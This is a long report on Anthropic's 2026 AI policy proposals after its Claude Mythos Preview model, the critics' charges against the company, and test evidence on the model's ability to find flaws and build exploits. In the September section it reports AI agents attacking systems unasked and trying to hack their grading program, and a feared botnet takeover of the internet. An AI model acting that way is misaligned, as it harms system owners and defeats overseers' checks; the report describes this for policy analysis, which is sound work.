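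The framework's cyber measures respond most directly to Mythos. If models find flaws much faster, the people who receive the reports and repair the software become the bottleneck. Anthropic therefore wanted the national cybersecurity agency and other coordinating bodies to have enough money to handle 10 to 100 times the current number of reported vulnerabilities, each in under seven days. It also wanted public money for maintaining and auditing open-source and older software, and for AI tools that write and check repairs. Operators of critical infrastructure, who use the software but did not build the AI or write the flawed code, would be legally required to install repairs at a frequency suited to their sector.

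Many of those operators are small. Anthropic proposed sending engineers to help water utilities, school districts, regional hospitals and rural electric cooperatives, starting with basic jobs like listing their equipment and taking control systems off the internet where possible. It also wanted a national reserve of specialised grid and water equipment that would take a long time to replace after an attack. It proposed a government team to track which groups were misusing AI for hacking, and legal protection for developers who share information about threats.

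### What the July statement kept and added

In July, Anthropic stated the developer rules in two sentences, one on the government's powers and one on developers' duties of testing, disclosure, independent evaluation and security.

The July statement summarizes Anthropic's proposal fairly, but it leaves out the thresholds that would exempt most companies and the safeguards that would restrain the government. Someone who read only the statement would have thought the proposal blunter than it was. The statement also omits the resilience measures, which is odd given its warning about hospitals and the energy grid.

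The July requests about foreign rivals, for tighter chip export controls and action against distillation, went beyond the framework. The framework has no chip controls and treats distillation as an attack for companies to monitor and report. Amodei's June essay did call for stronger chip controls and credited existing ones as a major contributor to the US lead over China.

These additions address a weakness in the argument for binding rules. A US law can't make a Chinese developer test its models or hold one back, and if the law slows American companies, it may help foreign ones catch up. Limiting foreign companies' supply of chips makes it harder for them to train comparable models. Distillation undermines that limit, because a developer that trains a model on a stronger model's outputs can reproduce some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating all the work.

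### How the request grew by November

In September Amodei went much further and called for the whole industry to slow down in making models more capable. He gave two reasons, neither of which was Mythos. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, known as recursive self-improvement.

The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This incident fits the premise about unplanned abilities at least as well as Mythos does, because the models misused their skills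 without any human attacker.

He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and asked governments to require the same of other leading developers. On 30 November, four weeks after the midterms, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined federal legislation based on five principles.

Two of the principles tighten duties already in the framework. Constantin reported that companies would assess risks every time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The June proposal had scheduled a report every six months and a system card at general release. Testing by government agencies or outside organisations would be mandatory, and Parekh adds that the power to block would cover internal training as well as releases. That closes a gap in the June proposal, whose remedies dealt only with deployment, even though a company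 can gain an advantage over its rivals, or lose control of a model, without ever selling it.

The remaining principles had no real equivalent in June. Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do in some banks. A "speed limit" would bar a developer for 60 to 90 days from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. The government could also block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security had improved to match, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

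Amodei considered two ways of setting the pace: capping the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or blocking models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he was open to both but more "enthusiastic" about blocking, because it gives companies a reason to build safer models. He suggested that a new law could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause was needed.

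His position on state laws hardened as well. In June he accepted that a sufficiently strong federal law could displace them on the functions it covered. By November he wanted any federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies should still answer in court for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but that lawsuits can't ensure safety without regulation. Amodei also backed three bills on chip controls, compared with the two he had named in June.

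He still opposed stopping AI development, which he called "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were the benefits of AI, his belief that companies can build it safely, and the danger of letting authoritarian states get ahead. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this misjudges the danger of continuing. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop, and Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

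Häggström's complaint was about Anthropic's voluntary commitments. The company delayed pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next generation of models, though Slashdot notes that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time. It also adopted a waiting period before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but set it at 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wanted in law. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and said it might get longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the difference to competition and pressure from investors. If so, the shorter wait is embarrassing for Anthropic but also decent evidence for its claim that voluntary restraint is not enough.

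## Why critics distrust the warning and the company behind it

Critics of Anthropic's warnings often disagree with one another. Some think the company exaggerates the danger of its models to sell them. Others think it wants rules that would protect it from competitors. Others believe the warnings but object that Anthropic is building the dangerous systems anyway. Few were responding to the July donation in particular, but Anthropic justified the donation with similar warnings and wanted it to help bring about similar rules. Several of the best-known critics also compete with Anthropic or have political reasons to oppose it, so readers should be careful about taking their word for it, though they may still be right.

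### Fear as marketing

When a company says a model is too dangerous to sell, it also implies that the model is very good. The announcement brings news coverage that would be hard to buy and makes customers want a model they can't have. Outsiders can't check the claims because they have no access. Most critics who call Mythos a marketing exercise accept that there is some danger, but they think Anthropic had strong reasons to make it sound as large as possible.

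Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, compared the launch to telling people you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million, provided you pick them as a customer. He called this "incredible marketing". He also suggested a motive beyond sales, since fear helps a company argue that control of AI should belong to "just us, because we're the trustworthy people".

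The joke is a little unfair about the money, since Anthropic had offered its Glasswing partners up to $100 million in free usage, though a free trial is also a normal way to win customers. Altman has an obvious commercial stake, and OpenAI's president is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future. Altman has also issued plenty of warnings himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He later likened building it to the Manhattan Project. None of this shows that he is wrong about Anthropic, and he conceded that some of the safety concerns are real.

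David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, made a milder version of the same complaint on the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts. He warned that Anthropic had a pattern of marketing itself through fear, but called the concern about hacking more legitimate. Another host dismissed the restricted release as mostly theater, but the group roughly agreed that companies should take the warning seriously and use the time to patch their systems. If Sacks is right about hacking, Mythos is a poor example of that pattern.

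Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, does not compete with Anthropic, but he has long criticized AI companies' claims. A day after the announcement, he argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the test had been easier than a real attack and that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. He felt that, to a certain degree, "we were played".

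In June, after Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale, Marcus summed up the company's method in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* as "Scare, hype, release." He traced it to 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous to publish. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped write that announcement. Marcus thinks they have been repeating the trick ever since, and he pointed out that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the Mythos warning.

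Marcus simplified when he wrote that Mythos was no longer too dangerous to release. The model that went on general sale in June was Fable 5, whose safeguards pass hacking requests to a weaker model. In April, Anthropic had given the lack of reliable safeguards as a reason for holding Mythos Preview back. Releasing a successor once it had those safeguards was consistent with that explanation, but also with "scare, hype, release", so the sequence of events can't settle which is right. Better evidence would be how well the safeguards work and whether the original claims about Mythos hold up.

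Heidy Khlaaf's objection depends less on motives. Khlaaf is a former OpenAI safety engineer and now the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies. She noted that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing automated security tools or given its false-positive rate, which is how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. A tool that flagged every line of code would find every real flaw but be useless, so the number of discoveries means little without a count of false alarms. The security researcher Bruce Schneier made the same point in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, comparing the published results to a highlight reel.

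Khlaaf also argued that Anthropic could present withholding the model, even from independent evaluators, as a public service, although doing so "obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims". In June the Guardian quoted her calling the announcement "a marketing post", according to the AI Now Institute. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used software project curl, also called the hype "primarily marketing" after Mythos found only one minor flaw in his code, Security Affairs reported in *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw in curl*.

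Anthropic said it restricted the release to give defenders a head start, and some outsiders with no model to sell also thought the danger was real. Walden (2026), in *Former national cyber director*, warned that the country was not ready for it. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos is a wake-up call for AI*, saw a step up in capability in both Mythos and a cybersecurity model from Altman's own company.

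The blogger Scott Alexander, who has worried about AI risk for years and does not work for an AI company, responded most directly to the accusation of bad faith. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argued that people with nothing to sell are just as frightened as the companies. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10% or higher. He also pointed to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, who left Google in 2023 to warn about it.

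Alexander also cites Amodei's personal history. A 62-page transcript shows Amodei debating the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Alexander says that at OpenAI, Amodei was "constantly insisting that their work was too dangerous to release". Marcus sees seven years of similar warnings as a routine, while Alexander sees much the same history as a sign that Amodei means what he says.

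Alexander is probably right that the fear is sincere, since Amodei could hardly have been promoting Anthropic in 2013. But sincerity is a weak defense here, because Khlaaf was asking how often Mythos raises false alarms, and most of Alexander's evidence is about whether AI could eventually destroy humanity. Someone who sincerely fears a technology might even be quicker than others to believe a frightening test result.

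The marketing charge also gives opponents of regulation only limited support. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus doubted that the model was as bad as Anthropic suggested, but he credited the company with "some admirable restraint" and worried that its competitors might show less. He concluded that the government needs to oversee what companies release. A friend had told him that outsiders find it "impossible to disentangle real concerns from fear mongering", which is a good reason to have someone independent check. The outside evaluators in Anthropic's framework would do something close to this, so a reader who suspects Anthropic of exaggerating might want its proposed rules more.

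### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is an old complaint about American business. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, describes it as a company taking control of the people who enforce a law it cannot repeal. Its example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a former federal airline regulator that approved no new major long-distance airlines in 40 years. Regulation constrained the established airlines but also protected them from new competitors. Critics of Anthropic usually use the term more broadly, to mean that the company wants to shape the rules in its own favor before they exist.

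Sacks made the best-known version of the charge in October 2025, when he was the White House "AI czar". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks replied to an X post by Jack Clark by saying that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He made these comments about six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

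The critics' theory is that fear leads to laws that cost money to follow. Anthropic can afford the lawyers and safety staff, but a start-up may not. A rule that costs Anthropic money could still leave it better off if it costs competitors more.

Sacks also disagreed with the company over AI policy. 404 Media reports that Anthropic had opposed a provision in Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, and had backed California's SB 53. Sacks accused it of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states. Amodei published a statement soon afterward, and the company responded to the accusation of political bias by citing research from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found Anthropic's main model less biased than most competitors' models.

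When Amodei published his plan for federal legislation in November 2026, Sacks called that "regulatory capture" too, Axios reported. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei was again asking the government to impose his own proposed rules on every frontier company, and that his ideas had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

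By then, writers on both the right and the left were suspicious of the company's finances. Doescher (2026), writing in the right-leaning Washington Examiner, argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, it needs the industry to remain an oligopoly, with rivals kept out. On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the real reason for wanting a slowdown could be the rate at which Anthropic and OpenAI were burning through money. They think the big companies may need a rest from competing with each other.

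Some critics who distrust Anthropic still support regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for thinking AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Wimbish and Dayen preferred to start with existing laws.

#### Leading the Future's alternative

Josh Vlasto, co-leader of Leading the Future, told CNBC that the group wants a single standard, a "broad, national, consistent framework". He urged Congress to act quickly because the technology is still young but people are adopting it fast. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, went further. He said that state laws are "hurting innovation" and that overriding them would be the foundation of anything his party does on AI.

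The case for a single federal standard is fairly strong in itself. A developer that offers a model online usually serves every state. If fifty states set different definitions, reporting requirements and deadlines, a ten-person company has to spend a much larger share of its income on compliance than Anthropic does. Someone who sincerely worries about start-ups could therefore prefer one demanding federal law to a dozen modest state ones.

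A "consistent" national standard could be demanding or nearly empty. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who helps lead his party's AI commission in the House, described "bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing". Bloomberg Government described Leading the Future's goal as filling Congress with allies who support lighter regulation. The group backed New York's RAISE Act after the governor weakened it, so it evidently accepts some rules. But its donors include OpenAI's president and investors in AI companies, who would benefit from light rules much as critics say Anthropic would benefit from heavy ones. If paying to influence rules that will apply to you is evidence of capture, it counts against both groups.

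#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered the charge in February, writing that good AI governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". The thresholds in its June framework spare small developers. So does SB 53, which requires only AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety protocols. Sacks's claim about start-ups is therefore a weak criticism of the laws Anthropic has promoted, although other state laws may well burden smaller companies.

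The thresholds don't protect every competitor, however. A company trying to catch up with Anthropic would need to spend billions on research and would come under the rules long before its revenue matched Anthropic's. It would have to pay for the same evaluations and security with less income. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, also worry that big companies will define safety to suit their own products. When a safety report rated AI companies in July, the French developer Mistral objected that it penalized open models. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral described "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" as a risk of its own. Mistral and closed-model companies like Anthropic have opposing commercial interests in this dispute.

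In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and wants strong safety rules, attacked it from the opposite side to Sacks. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the draft offered too little federal protection in exchange for overriding state laws. He also thought it would make a dangerous model too hard to block, because the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a court, probably by relying on an evaluator the developer had picked. To him, Anthropic appeared to be "choosing to prioritize their business interests".

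Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft turned the June framework into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. He argued that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and said the draft left child protection, whistleblower laws and ordinary liability to the states. He promised to revise it so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. He wanted a meaningful legal test for blocking models, to prevent abuse, but agreed that the test couldn't be so strict that the government never used the power.

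If the leaked draft is evidence of regulatory capture, it points to a different kind than Sacks described. He accused Anthropic of wanting too much regulation in order to burden others, while Mowshowitz suspected it of accepting too little in order to spare itself. Both could be partly right, since the ideal law for an established company would burden its challengers in ways that the company itself could easily tolerate. Anthropic may also have just been trying to write something Congress might pass. Cimino noted that some members are reluctant to support any AI bill that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a federal law that mostly left states free to go further, which suggests that criticism from people like Mowshowitz had some effect, or at least that Anthropic was not very attached to its draft.

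### Warning while racing

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, accepts that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but argues that a company that believes this should not behave as Anthropic does. On 18 November it published a signed statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control, "yet races to build it first". The statement accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

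CAIS timed the statement for the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The initial public offering raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Within a week the statement had more than 1,000 signatories. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) fairly called them a "rare coalition", since they include both the founders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Most of the prominent names are academics, but several signatories have commercial interests in AI. Verdon runs the AI hardware company Extropic, Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI.

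Marcus signed too. He had argued that a system can do harm without being as capable as its makers claim, so he could, without contradicting himself, accuse a company of both exaggerating the danger and recklessly creating it.

*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported three charges that CAIS made to support the statement. CAIS said that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and that in February it removed its unilateral pause commitments from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Those commitments had required Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell too far behind its models, whatever its competitors did. CAIS's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* described the change at the time as the removal of "a core safety commitment".

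The February change is probably the most damaging of the three, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of Anthropic's motives. The company relaxed a rule it had set for itself in the same month that it made its first gift to Public First Action to promote rules for the whole industry.

Later events sharpened the contrast. In June Anthropic called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", and Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* covered that proposal alongside the launch of Fable 5, a significantly more capable model than earlier public releases. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* added the company's filing to go public to the same timeline. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, having spent three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported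 his view that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Alexander cites Coxon as someone who warns about AI without profiting from it, and thinks Coxon gave up millions of dollars in shares. The resignation is therefore good evidence that the fears are sincere, but it also reflects badly on Anthropic's conduct.

Anthropic replied to Coxon that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company cited its testing for dangerous abilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it said sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. The policy was not the best evidence to cite, because Anthropic had removed the unilateral pause commitments from it seven months earlier.

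Anthropic's deeper reply is Amodei's argument that stopping alone would achieve little, because rivals are only months behind. Anthropic would presumably also lose much of its influence over legislation. On this view, the company should stay at the frontier while asking governments for rules that bind every company.

That position is not inconsistent in itself. The owner of a fishing boat can campaign for catch limits and keep fishing until they exist, because one boat staying in harbor won't save the fish. Marcus mocked Anthropic for wanting a pause option that it would "probably never in a million years invoke unilaterally", but Anthropic could reply that it never meant the proposal as a plan to pause alone.

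The analogy fails in two ways. First, Anthropic had told people it would stay in harbor under certain conditions, and some of them may have trusted it, worked for it or invested in it for that reason. Second, a fishing boat only takes its share, but a leading AI company can make its competitors go faster. If Anthropic's models push OpenAI and Google to release theirs sooner, Anthropic is helping to create the competition it gives as its reason for continuing. The size of this effect is hard to estimate. Other companies were also weakening their safety pledges, as Axios reported in July, and they might have raced just as hard without Anthropic.

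The argument for staying at the frontier also has no obvious limit, because it applies equally to mildly and very dangerous models as long as a competitor is close behind. The unilateral commitments had set a limit, and without them outsiders have to trust the company's judgment about when to stop. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, described the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Evidence that Amodei is sincere does not address this concern, which is about self-deception rather than lying.

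Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced its six-week delay and 14-day waiting period, which are at least some unilateral restraint. The signatories would probably not agree on what it should have done instead, because some want to stop AI development and others want to accelerate it. For those who believe the warnings, though, a law binding Anthropic and its rivals would fix much of what they object to. They have more reason to make sure the rules are strict enough to constrain Anthropic than to oppose its campaign for binding rules.

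## How serious the security threat from Mythos was

Whether Anthropic exaggerated the threat is partly a factual question, and outsiders had a fair amount of evidence on it by July 2026. Nearly all the tests of Claude Mythos Preview's abilities came out between April and June. Most of the evidence about the consequences, such as how many flaws people repaired and how many flaws attackers exploited, came out between September and November, too late to have influenced the donation.

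Much of the argument about Mythos arose because people treated finding vulnerabilities and building exploits as one skill. There is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at building exploits. It was also very good at finding vulnerabilities, but so were several models that were already publicly available, so its contribution there is much less clear.

### Building exploits

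*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the day Anthropic announced the model, reports the company's own tests. The best-known test used flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs programs embedded in web pages. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the flaws, and Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had already fixed them in the browser's next version. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model succeeded 181 times and got part of the way another 29 times.

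Those 181 were successful attempts, not 181 different flaws, and they worked against one component of the browser. To take over a victim's computer, an attacker usually has to get past other defenses too. Still, the gap between 2 and 181 is far too large to be luck.

Anthropic also ran its models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash they could cause on a five-level scale, where the fifth level means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level on ten fully patched projects. Ten is few given the roughly 7,000 starting points the model had, but no earlier Claude model had come close to that level.

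Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 publicly known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half. Criminals do much of their damage with known flaws because many people are slow to install updates. Professional testers told Anthropic that some of the exploits Mythos Preview wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. Users may therefore have much less time to update than before.

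Carlini and colleagues also reported that Mythos Preview found Linux flaws an attacker could trigger over a network, but failed to exploit any of them after several thousand scans because the system's other defenses blocked it. It did better when it started with an ordinary user's access to the machine. With no human help after the first instruction, it also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that let anyone on the internet take full control of certain servers.

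Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. If that is typical, many more people could carry out a sophisticated attack than before. But this is only an anecdote, and Carlini and colleagues don't give a success rate for beginners.

#### Tests with outside involvement

In May, researchers released two harder benchmarks, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported the results. Both benchmarks identify the flaw for the model, so they measure exploit development almost in isolation.

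ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview ran its own code in the engine on 21 of them. No other model did so with the same tools, though one did so twice with custom tools. ExploitGym covers 898 flaws and gives a model two hours for each. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. The test's main version switches off some standard defenses, which makes it easier than a real attack, but many of the flaws probably cannot be exploited in this way.

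Anthropic ran the Claude models for both ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and some of its researchers contributed to ExploitGym. But ExploitBench includes its own review of the transcripts, so its result is a reasonable check on Anthropic's April claims.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had no product to promote. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* used two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

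The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimated that it would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished.

AISI later tested the newer version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received. It completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. This result is probably the most relevant to Anthropic's July warning about the energy grid, because power companies use such systems to run physical equipment.

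The simulated networks, however, had no active defenders and lacked some of the security tools that real companies use. The model also faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. An attacker with a 60% success rate can try again on an unmonitored network, but on a monitored one the first failure might alert the defenders.

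#### How large the jump was

The research organization Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into a single index and compared each new model with the trend since early 2025. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), it estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, so the model did roughly as well on these tasks as Epoch AI would have expected from a model in late 2026. The interval is wide, but even 3 months would be a noticeable jump.

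Seven months is also a fairly modest head start, since on the earlier trend developers would have reached this level by about the end of the year. In a similar forecast from Anthropic, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027.

Some skeptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests, and that its public release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so even a large difference in ability would barely show. On the newer exploit benchmarks, the version that Anthropic's partners received clearly outscored GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's uneventful release is therefore somewhat reassuring about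 models in general, but it doesn't directly show what would have happened if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on sale.

### Finding vulnerabilities

Anthropic's claim of "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities began as an extrapolation. By April, expert contractors had manually reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the rest of the findings held up equally well, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more rated high severity, the next level down.

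The 198 were probably not a random sample, because Anthropic sent the findings it considered most severe for human review first. Outsiders also had little to check, because maintainers, the people who look after the software, had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, and publishing details of the rest would have helped attackers. For some of the rest, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are like digital fingerprints. These let people confirm later that the company already had a particular finding in April, but not how serious it was.

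Better figures came on 22 May. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4%, or 1,094, deserved a high or critical rating. At that rate, the 6,202 findings would include a little under 3,900 serious flaws.

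By July, reviewers had confirmed about a thousand serious vulnerabilities in open-source code, and "thousands" was a reasonable projection. Anthropic's roughly 50 Glasswing partners had also reported more than ten thousand in their own software. The partners' figure is hard to check because it relies on their judgment about private code, although a company has no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of vulnerabilities in its own products.

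A count of vulnerabilities is a poor measure of danger. One of Anthropic's showcase examples was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library. Automated tools had run the flawed line of code five million times without detecting the problem. Finding it shows how well the model reads code, but Carlini and colleagues didn't consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

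#### The effect of spending

Public records show that vulnerability discoveries rose sharply after Mythos Preview arrived. Epoch AI found that the number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

The model may not account for all of this, because Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in free usage and a great deal of urgency. A company that spends much more on searching its code will find more flaws, whichever model it uses. Epoch AI therefore could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget, and it noted that those models were already very good.

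Firefox offers one of the better comparisons between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, because both models searched it for flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. The difference is more impressive because Opus 4.6 went first and should have had easier flaws to find, though the two searches may not have been equally thorough. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers but noted that it hadn't found entirely new kinds of flaw.

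The Decoder reports that in tests by the security company XBOW, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could read the source code. XBOW called this a major advance, but also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times to search the operating system OpenBSD for flaws, at a total cost of under $20,000. It found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems. Many criminal groups could afford that, although the money paid only for a list of flaws and not for finished exploits.

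#### The curl result

The best-known counterexample is Daniel Stenberg's curl, a program for transferring data that runs on phones, cars, televisions and servers. Stenberg accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview, but after some delay someone else ran the scan and sent him the report. It covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) explained in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that his team spent several hours checking them and judged only one to be a real vulnerability, of low severity. Three were false alarms and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

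Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced flaws than earlier tools had. But those tools had already been used on curl for most of a year, leading to between 200 and 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledged that Mythos Preview was searching code that other AI systems had largely cleaned, and that it might do better elsewhere. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

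The result is evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview could find serious holes in anything. It is weaker evidence that AI-assisted hacking is not dangerous, and Stenberg did not hold that view. He wrote that all modern AI models are good at finding security problems, and that any project that had not yet used them would probably find a huge number of flaws by doing so.

#### AISLE's small models

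AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, tried to reproduce Anthropic's showcase results with much cheaper models. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models he tested recognized the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens, the chunks of text that AI companies charge for. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and one of eight models fully worked it out while another got partway.

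Stanislav Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, concluded that the advantage in finding software flaws lies in the system around a model rather than in the model itself. A company can build software that picks out suspicious code, sends it to cheap models and checks their answers. On that view, Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview would do little to keep attackers from finding flaws.

But his test was much easier than the task Mythos Preview had faced. AISLE gave each model the relevant code and some context, while Mythos Preview had to find the flaw in an entire project. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester, someone who breaks into systems to test their security, points out that the OpenBSD prompt also hinted at what to look for. Most of the small models that spotted the FreeBSD flaw also reported a flaw in the repaired code. Only one model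 answered correctly every time, so a company would still need a way to filter out false alarms.

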